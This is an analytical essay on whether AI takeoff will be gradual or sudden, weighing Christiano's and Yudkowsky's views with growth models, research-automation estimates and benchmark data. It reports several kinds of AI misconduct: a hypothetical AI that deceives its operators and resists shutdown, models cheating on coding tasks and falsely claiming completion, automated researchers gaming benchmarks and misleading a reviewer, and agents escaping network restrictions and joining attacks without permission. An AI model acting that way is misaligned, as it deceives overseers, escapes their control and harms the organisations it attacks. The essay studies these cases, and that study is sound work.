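The equation dA/dt = cA^p treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in rounds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capability growing in rounds can become infinite in finite time only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero quickly enough. For example, if each generation adds the square of its own capability, following the rule behind the last row of the growth table, capability starting from 1 goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. With rounds of fixed length it never reaches infinity, whereas the same rule applied continuously at the same rate would reach it by the end of the first generation.

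In an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at four years. In reality, something will probably stop the doubling time from shrinking forever, such as the time it takes to make a new kind of chip or train a model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal case.

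For the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, this is less reassuring than it sounds, because with three-month generations the sequence above passes three million in 15 months. Burtsev's model includes a firmer limit: however many researchers and chips a laboratory adds, the speed of amplification is limited by the time an improvement takes to produce a better researcher. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six-month generations, a small extra gain takes at least ten months to double its effect.

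Long gaps between releases create a different problem. Suppose a company's best system improves tenfold each year, on some scale, and the company releases a new one every six months. Each release is then about three times better than the last. If AI makes the research five times faster and the release schedule stays the same, each is about 300 times better. A researcher at the company might well call this gradual, because growth inside the laboratory has been continuous. But the takeoff is sudden for everyone else, because no system already in use is nearly as powerful as the new one. As the essay points out, society would then lose its chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

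Burtsev also considers several laboratories at once. Suppose each of two laboratories gets back 0.7 of every improvement from its own research, and another 0.4 from improvements that its rival publishes or that staff bring with them. Neither could sustain the process alone, but the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. This fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's early picture of one project getting ahead of everyone, because Christiano expects firms to share AI-made improvements much as they share human-made ones. It also means that testing each company separately cannot show that an industry is below the threshold.

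### Davidson's and Forethought's estimates

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantified the gradual view in 2023. His model uses *effective compute*, the computing power of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His central guess was that full automation would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. In the model, spending grows, chips and algorithms improve, and AI speeds up the work on chips and algorithms as it learns to do more of it. The tasks AI can't yet do limit how much it speeds up that work.

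The result was a takeoff of about three years. Past growth rates give a similar figure even if AI contributes nothing. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the computing power of training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these amount to a 12- to 15-fold increase a year, or a 10,000-fold increase in about three and a half years. Davidson gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff of less than a year without any discontinuity. He expected the further step to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

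His 20% refers to what AI could do, so the takeoff he measures may start well before companies use AI that widely or economists see its effect on world output. More importantly, the model assumes that ability rises with effective compute and that no small design change is worth a thousandfold increase in that compute. It shows that smooth inputs can produce a very short takeoff, but it can't be evidence against Yudkowsky because it assumes from the start that he is wrong.

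In 2025 Davidson, who had moved to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, worked with Daniel Eth and Tom Houlden to examine an explosion in software alone, in which AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Their analysis centers on the return to research, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Twice the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, their extra work more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows.

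Davidson and Houlden used a central value of about 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Growth at r = 1.2 is explosive in the mathematical sense but not very fast. If twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a day, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take about nine years if the first takes a year, or about nine months if the first takes a month. The starting speed therefore matters as much as r. Christiano's crossover argument implies that AI research should start at about the speed of human research, since anything faster would already have taken over. The argument fails if companies can suddenly switch on millions of copies of a new system that has just become good enough.

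In the same model, Christiano's own doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months require p = 2, but with a fixed stock of chips, p stays below 2 as long as ideas get any harder to find. He would also need growing hardware, or AI researchers who become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and he probably expects both. The essay on intelligence explosions treats models of this type as a lower limit because they count only gains in efficiency and leave out gains in the researchers' intelligence.

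Davidson and Houlden estimated a probability of about 60% that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into one. Both percentages are based on judgments about uncertain inputs rather than on observations.

The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million of them would have to share a fixed stock of chips. In 2024 OpenAI used roughly 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If half of all research time goes on thinking and half on waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. But better thinkers may choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. Economists have tried to measure how far research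 labour can replace computing power, but their findings are inconclusive.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that runs two processes, each using half of its compute. If AI cuts the compute one of them needs by a factor of ten, the total falls by 45%. Even if that process comes to need no compute at all, efficiency only doubles, and any further gains have to come from the other process. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve whatever is left.

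### Measurements of AI doing AI research

The most quoted figure comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the same kind of system that did part of the work also judged how large that part was. Even so, lenient ratings alone would not explain such a large rise.

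However, AI's share of the work is different from the speed-up it produces. If people used to do that 26% themselves and now spend no time on it, each of them gets through about 1.35 times as much as before. In practice they still supervise the AI, so the gain is smaller. Even if it needed no supervision, AI would have to do half of the work to double the pace, 90% to increase it tenfold and 99% to increase it a hundredfold. This gives Yudkowsky some support, because the last few per cent matter most. While people are still needed for a tenth of the work, the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold, but that limit disappears once they are no longer needed. A steady rise in AI's share could therefore produce a very sharp rise in pace near the end, unless experiments or chips limit it.

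*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that growing AI participation doesn't by itself show that self-improvement is sustained, because each round of improvements has to make the next round more productive. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) turns this into a test, by which a system shows *recursive gain* if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Improvements can arrive faster even when systems fail this test, because a company can put more and more work into improvements that are each harder than the last. An index of who leads the work doesn't distinguish this kind of speedup from recursive gain.

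Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) comes closer to the right question, and it reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Christiano suggested in November that the pace had roughly doubled. Both could be right, because the pace could have doubled for a few months without the company calling it sustained, and Christiano may have drawn on several more months of data. Either way, the cause is uncertain because spending on chips rose steeply over the same period.

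Cunningham, of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, and his colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Their calculation traces how an improvement in AI leads to further improvement.

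1. Raising software efficiency by roughly 15% raises a model's score by one point.
2. A model that scores one point higher makes AI research more productive by some percentage, which is the least certain number in the calculation.
3. More productive research raises software efficiency in turn. They estimate the return at about 1, since efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year.

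The loop sustains itself only if the gain in the second step is at least 15%. Based on the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that this gain has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. A 15% improvement therefore produces a further improvement of about 9%, which corresponds to a chain reaction with a multiplication factor, k, of about 0.6. They say the figure seems to be rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

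Their conclusion is fragile, as they more or less acknowledge. The next table uses other published estimates of how fast algorithms improve and keeps the rest of the calculation the same. These estimates don't all cover the same parts of training.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
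| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the estimated 9% is already above the threshold. But the threshold could also be higher than 15%, if research inputs have grown much faster than threefold a year and the return on them is therefore below 1. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

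The 9% figure also has problems. It is based on engineers' own reports of their productivity, and an engineer who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment. These reports also vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview put them at roughly four times. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

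Cunningham and colleagues also calculate the same number another way, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older estimates put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would sustain itself only once AI researchers accounted for about half of all research spending, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. This is much less explosive than the engineers' reports suggest. The companies don't publish the spending share, so outsiders can't check which calculation is more accurate.

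If the loop passes the threshold, it may do so only for certain abilities. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in optimising code and in parts of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could let software efficiency accelerate while the abilities that most of the economy needs do not. A laboratory could then have AI far better than people at designing AI while its other products improved no faster than before. In that case, Christiano would be wrong to predict a trillion dollars of value elsewhere, and wrong to expect AI to become superhuman at AI research at about the same time as at other work. The world outside the laboratory would look much more as Yudkowsky described it.

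## Whether early failures will teach enough to prevent the last one

Even if AI research speeds up inside a laboratory while the outside world looks much the same, the laboratory will still see its own systems fail in small ways. A gradual takeoff gives researchers more time to study these failures, but the extra time helps only if the lessons from weaker systems still hold for stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think most of them won't.

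### What people can learn before the critical try

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that trial and error stops working at the critical try, because a failure leaves nobody to try again. His standard for success is low, since he would settle for an AI that performs one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

He does believe the problem can be solved. If people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything, he thinks they would find the answer within a century, and it might be simple. Neural-network researchers spent decades using a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid before they learned that a much simpler one, the ReLU, works better. He expects the first attempt to align a dangerous AI to rely on similarly fragile methods.

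Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the separate claim that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He points out that researchers already have small models that reproduce alignment failures, theoretical questions they can't answer, and standards they can't yet meet for *interpretability* (working out what happens inside a network). But companies can go ahead without a solution, and researchers can't tell which of their small models resembles the real danger. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less.

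Engineers who send a lander to Mars also get only one landing, but they can test the parachute on Earth and correct for the thinner Martian air because they know its density. Alignment researchers can run tests too, but they have no comparable theory for working out what to correct for.

Christiano's accusation is slightly unfair, since Yudkowsky granted in 2022 that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. Yudkowsky denies that it will be enough. In a later exchange he said that guessing the solution would still be "impossibly hard" even with some safe, weaker tries, and that humanity should stop and make people more intelligent before continuing. Both men expect useful experiments before the critical try, but they disagree about how far the results will carry over to it.

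### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, posted in 2022, Soares gives the most detailed argument that lessons from early failures won't carry over to more capable AIs. He expects some team to build an AI that becomes good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It might never have practised its most impressive feats. Soares calls this change the *sharp left turn*, and he predicts that the AI's abilities will extend to the new subjects but its good behaviour will not.

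He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue goals that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system makes the turn. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails, because shutdown interferes with almost any goal. The system begins to deceive its operators when that is useful.

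Soares expects this asymmetry because very different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think. He compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into once they come close enough. A system's ultimate goals, he argues, can vary independently of how well it thinks, and nothing comparable pulls them towards what its developers want. For example, natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led to offspring. When humans became able to reason about offspring directly, they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of offspring, and they even invented condoms to have sex without producing any.

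The turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement, but it does require AI to cross something like the gap between chimpanzees and humans, so the argument shares the weaknesses of that comparison. Christiano also objects that developers can shape their systems on purpose, which he thinks makes animal breeding a better analogy than natural selection. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely be that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond human ability. He calls this conclusion "much more tentative" than the one Yudkowsky draws from evolution.

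A commenter on Soares's post asked why an AI couldn't learn to do superhuman science long before it learned to pursue a goal consistently, which includes avoiding shutdown. Soares could answer that both skills depend on the same underlying structure. But the commenter noted that matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, and people who learned to produce vast amounts of energy still can't turn it into large amounts of matter. If an AI can learn to do superhuman science that much earlier, researchers might get the kind of assistant that Christiano hopes for.

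Soares expects AI systems to keep getting better on measures of alignment until the turn, so good scores don't reassure him. He concedes that this is inconvenient, because people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without a turn might too. But he says only that he hopes to recognise those thresholds when he sees them. His claim is therefore hard to refute, and little of what today's systems do can support it.

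*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than abilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much the AI does on its own and how closely people supervise it, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

### Whether a capable AI would hide its abilities

Yudkowsky thinks AI systems will learn to look safe in stages. He expects that before any AI makes serious plans to avoid detection, a weaker one will understand just enough to avoid some actions its operators would notice and dislike. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he predicted that the operators would most likely be pleased with the weaker AI. If they were alarmed and stopped, he thought they would fail to align it and somebody else would go ahead.

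In 2022 he also argued that AI systems will at some point start changing their outward behaviour to look aligned. If this happens about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems, roughly half of the problems will first appear in systems that already deceive the people studying them.

Christiano replies that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and that this training selects aggressively against any system that holds back its abilities. He expects that by the time one system can design molecular machines, people will have seen others do something only slightly less impressive.

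He also thinks the argument about order proves little, because researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, people die whatever the later problems are, and if they solve it, they can then study those problems. If, to use invented figures, they have a 50% chance of solving deception and then an 80% chance of solving the rest, their overall chance is 40%. Deception's ability to hide the later problems doesn't lower that chance further. The weak point is that researchers may be unable to tell whether they have solved deception, since a system that deceives well looks the same from outside as one that doesn't deceive.

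Christiano's first reply is also much stronger on abilities than on motives. Training rewards a system for showing what it can do, whatever its motives, and he accepts that systems with very different motives would all behave well in training. Selection works only on tasks that developers can score. A system that learned to write code under constant testing could still deliberately fail at a task without a reliable test, and alignment research includes many such tasks.

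Today's AI systems are often dishonest in ways that are easy to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which companies gave their models impossible coding tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases by default, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. Christiano can fairly say that dishonesty has shown up in systems too weak to take over the world, and that developers can measure it. But the testers knew in advance that any claim of success was false, which they wouldn't know on a real research problem. The tests also don't show whether models hide abilities.

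### Whether AI can do the alignment research first

Christiano expects AI to be able to generate ideas, find their flaws and suggest changes well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he thinks it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He accepts that this doesn't guarantee a solution to alignment, because AI systems may fail where people failed. But if AI speeds up both kinds of research, faster AI progress doesn't by itself cause alignment research to fall behind.

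Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to make a decisive contribution would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't tell whether its proposal was sound. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. He also expects AI to become superhuman at research about when it becomes superhuman at persuasion, and probably earlier, since companies train it mainly for research and give it research tools.

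*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested part of this hope with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The study covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small open model, and sharing their results. Each method could use only about 30 minutes on one powerful chip and could not copy answers from a stronger AI.

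The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five safety benchmarks, so a method had to improve every one to score above zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the AI researchers optimised for just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

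For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours on each idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the AI, which kept the best of about 150 scored methods, while the people had no chance to revise their ideas.

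In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 helped to align a stronger model by creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After around 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% in simulated conversations that probe for all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (156 and 158), or about seven weeks of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reported in September 2026.

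These results support Christiano's claim that AI can do useful alignment work before it can overpower anyone. Each AI researcher also cost only about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150. But people had already identified all ten failures and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues left out problems that are hard to check, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, which Christiano and his research centre made their subject in 2021. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, so their results provide little evidence about a sharp left turn.

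Chen and colleagues also counted cheating, and found it in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases the AI researcher reran the same model hoping for a lucky score. In ten it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step. Some methods involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was also Opus 4.8, so the count includes only cheating that one copy of the model could recognise in another, and they note that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

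Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no AI is secretly working against its developers. In the plan they examine, developers use each generation of AI to help judge whether the next is safe. That judgment depends on questions that no test settles, such as how well an honesty benchmark predicts what a system will do after release. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

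Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all five miss it in about one case in 3,000. If there is also a 5% chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all miss it, all five miss it in at least one case in 20. Someone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk more than 150-fold, even though the 20% figure is correct for each study.

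Christiano's point about checking has a serious problem. Running a program is an easy way to check it, but some errors come to light only in later experiments. Physicists eventually abandoned the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, because experiments went against it. Alignment researchers may not get to run such an experiment if a company deploys the system first.

Human reviewers do catch some errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. These reviewers had an unusual advantage because they had already worked on the questions.

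### Whether training makes one leap or many small steps

Yudkowsky described the move from lower to higher intelligence as a "drastic shift" that gives a system new options and probably new ways of thinking. Problems that developers fixed at a safe level of intelligence may then come back. Christiano doesn't think any foreseeable way of building AI would require such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He also expects early transformative AI to carry out large projects by combining abilities it learned on smaller tasks, at first working alongside many people.

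Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute and a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, is closer to Yudkowsky on this question. He told Reed (2026) that he expects a "phase shift" when AI passes human level, and that all the present evidence comes from before it. He disagreed about this with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in about 2018, when Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew.

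Irving's example comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot of about 2022. Its developers had trained it mostly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After they trained it on poetry as well, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Its good behaviour did not carry over to a new kind of task, as Soares would predict. But the researchers saw the failure and could change the data or the method, which is the kind of learning Christiano has in mind. Developers can always try again if an experiment produces a weak model, but Irving worries that they may not be able to after a serious enough failure.

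In an exchange under the review of the sharp-left-turn debate, an optimist argued that AI will probably improve smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation and add whatever its training lacked. Someone replied, admitting the paraphrase was uncharitable, that this amounted to saying no sharp left turn will ever happen because none has happened yet. But the optimist had already made an exception for recursive self-improvement, particularly without people involved, and wanted to ban it.

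Developing AI in small steps does not automatically make it safe. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of a serious alignment failure. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%. If developers make the steps half as large, they need twenty generations, and if each carries half the risk, the total is still about 40%. But if they catch and repair nine failures in ten before building the next generation, the chance of an unrepaired failure over the original ten generations falls to about 5%.

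Christiano's case therefore depends more on whether developers can fix failures than on how small the steps between systems are. The experiment with Sonnet 5 suggests that one model can help repair a slightly stronger one, at least for failures people can measure. But if a new generation arrives every seven weeks and understanding a failure takes three months, developers will build the next system before they have learned from the last. Christiano's recent estimates of the pace of development suggest this is more likely than he previously thought.

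### Whether people would act on the warnings

In 2018 Christiano wrote that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where crazy things were already happening and everyone was probably "freaking out". Yudkowsky asked whether he meant the way people were freaking out about Covid. In September 2021, rich countries had most of the vaccines they needed and were not scrambling to build more factories, and the US medicines regulator was still working at its usual pace. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was imagining that other people would respond to a crisis the way people already worried about AI would.

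Yudkowsky therefore thought that the first group with a powerful aligned AI would need to perform a *pivotal act*, a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He didn't advocate this, but used it as a rough measure of the power required. He thought no weaker act would work, because an AI that could stop every other developer would be powerful enough to be dangerous itself. He also thought the group would have little time, guessing that five others would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.

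Christiano thinks looking for one decisive act leads to unrealistic plans. In his view, aligned AI could lower the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth, for example by closing security holes first. He also warned that a laboratory with enough hard power to destroy everyone's chips could dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Much of his dispute with MIRI follows from their views of takeoff, because the efforts of many groups with similar aligned systems can add up, whereas a great deal depends on what a single group does if it is far ahead.

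Both men could cite the events of 2026 in support of their views. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems without permission. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

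The companies did react. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In February it had dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported at the time, so the summer pause went beyond what its policy then required.

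The pauses did not prevent further failures. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The Next Web also reported a test by the AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, successfully attacked simulated targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the test counted only successful attacks. Even so, experience with the earlier model had not been enough to remove the behaviour.

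Governments responded more slowly, which fits Yudkowsky's comparison with Covid. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July. New York's law on frontier AI takes effect only in January 2027, according to Mondaq. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". By then some of the companies were asking for more, including OpenAI, which had called for mandatory national rules earlier that month, according to Reuters.

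Nobody has used AI for anything like a pivotal act. The pauses were ordinary decisions by companies whose own systems had revealed a danger, as one would expect on Christiano's view. But they lasted only weeks and did not bind the companies' rivals. Irving thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow development substantially if they agreed to, but he says the company heads don't want to hear arguments for slowing down unilaterally.

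MIRI has also turned to the public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI hopes people might rise up against AI if somebody made the case clearly enough, which is a more optimistic view of society than Yudkowsky took in 2021.

### Whether the 2025 book needs a sudden takeoff

MIRI tried to make that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and reviewers disagreed about whether the book's conclusion depends on a sudden takeoff. Clara Collier, who reviewed it for Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, later withdrew her claim that its argument depends on "foom", which she called the most extreme formulation. She did so in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review. But she still thinks the book's scenario makes sense only if there is "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

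William MacAskill also argued against the book. Commenting under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he denied believing that everything will be fine as long as AI keeps improving on trend. He is more optimistic than many about takeover risk, but he was disputing the book's near-certainty of ruin, not a claim that there is, say, a 10% chance of it. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the book's first two parts as the best available explanation of the danger for general readers, but finds the thesis unpersuasive because the book leaves crucial counterarguments unanswered.

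Yudkowsky gave MIRI's basic answer in 2021. He imagined crude AI persuading voters in a few developed countries to open their borders and allow more construction, so that world output doubled over four years before anyone built real AGI. That would be a gradual takeoff by Christiano's test, and Yudkowsky's response was "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." However smoothly AI improves, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and people will have to make it safe using methods they developed on systems that couldn't.

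He is right that a smooth curve still crosses that line. But if the last system that would lose is almost identical to the first that would win, most of what people learned from one should apply to the other. Disaster is nearly certain only if something important changes between them. Collier is therefore right that the argument needs a discontinuity, but it could be in the AI's behaviour rather than its ability. A slightly more capable system might stop hiding its own goals once it expected to win. That would happen only if the system already had such goals and its developers had failed to find them during the years when it was too weak to act on them.

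## What measured progress since 2021 shows

Nobody can yet test how an AI behaves once it expects to win, but researchers have tested AI capabilities almost continuously since 2021. Christiano's view implies fairly clear predictions about the results. In 2021 he expected steady gains as companies built larger models, and on many tasks he expected AI to take a long time to progress from weak human performance to the best human performance. He called deep learning, the method behind today's AI, an "absolutely stereotypical industry" that was growing more and more predictable. New ideas still helped, but he thought they increasingly helped no more than a modest increase in model size would.

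Yudkowsky expected jumps but declined to predict where. He had long argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the scale of all possible minds, which suggests that AI should cross it quickly. He also doubted that the usual measurements capture what matters. When Christiano proposed tracking AI's performance task by task, Yudkowsky asked how he would measure the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether the numbers would reflect the qualitative change many people had felt. He thought GPT-3 had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", like a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations and is therefore almost worthless. Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was still dumb.

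A long run of steady scores favours Christiano's view, but only moderately, because it doesn't contradict any forecast Yudkowsky made. A sudden rise on one test is harder to interpret because the test itself can cause it.

### How a test can make steady progress look sudden

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an AI fails the whole task if it gets any of them wrong. If errors are independent, its chance of success is its reliability on one step raised to the twentieth power. At 90% reliability it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time.

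| Reliability per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 90% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 36% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

If an AI's error rate per step halves every six months, its accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99% in about 20 months. Measured by errors per step, it improves steadily throughout. Over the same period, it goes from usually failing 20-step tasks to usually completing them, but it completes almost no 200-step tasks until the end.

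Researchers argued about this effect under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters. Many readers took this as a sign that larger models might gain dangerous abilities without warning.

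Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for some correct digits, its arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Later work partly revived the original claim. It found tasks on which models do no better than chance until their general ability to predict text passes a certain point, even when the scoring gives partial credit.

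Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a finer measure would have made many jumps predictable. The jumps still matter when a partly correct result is useless. A bank can't use a sum with only most of the digits right, and a hacker whose attack fails at the last step doesn't get in.

OpenAI has since suggested *perplexity*, one of the smoothest measures available, as a guide to the pace of AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, the company published figures in late 2026 for how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time. Perplexity can fall for years without showing which new task a model is about to master.

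### General ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known attempt to put all models on one scale. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each benchmark (a standard set of test problems), with scores rising fastest when a model's ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. It then finds the ability that best explains all of a model's results. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

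According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first *reasoning models* appeared in September 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that training gained only 6 points a year. Thirteen reasoning models held the record between September 2024 and June 2026. After OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, none beat its predecessor by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026 with a score of 166 (Epoch AI first published 167), close to the line.

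This is roughly what Christiano expected, but the index is a limited test of his view. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026, runs from 159 to 166, so a jump worth several months of progress could fail to show up on the index. Combining many benchmarks also smooths out jumps in any one of them. In 2021, Yudkowsky made a similar point about world output, saying it stays on trend because it adds up so many little things. The index would show a sudden, large improvement in a model's abilities across the board, but might not show one in a single dangerous ability.

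Scores for separate subjects do diverge. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored only 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the current rate.

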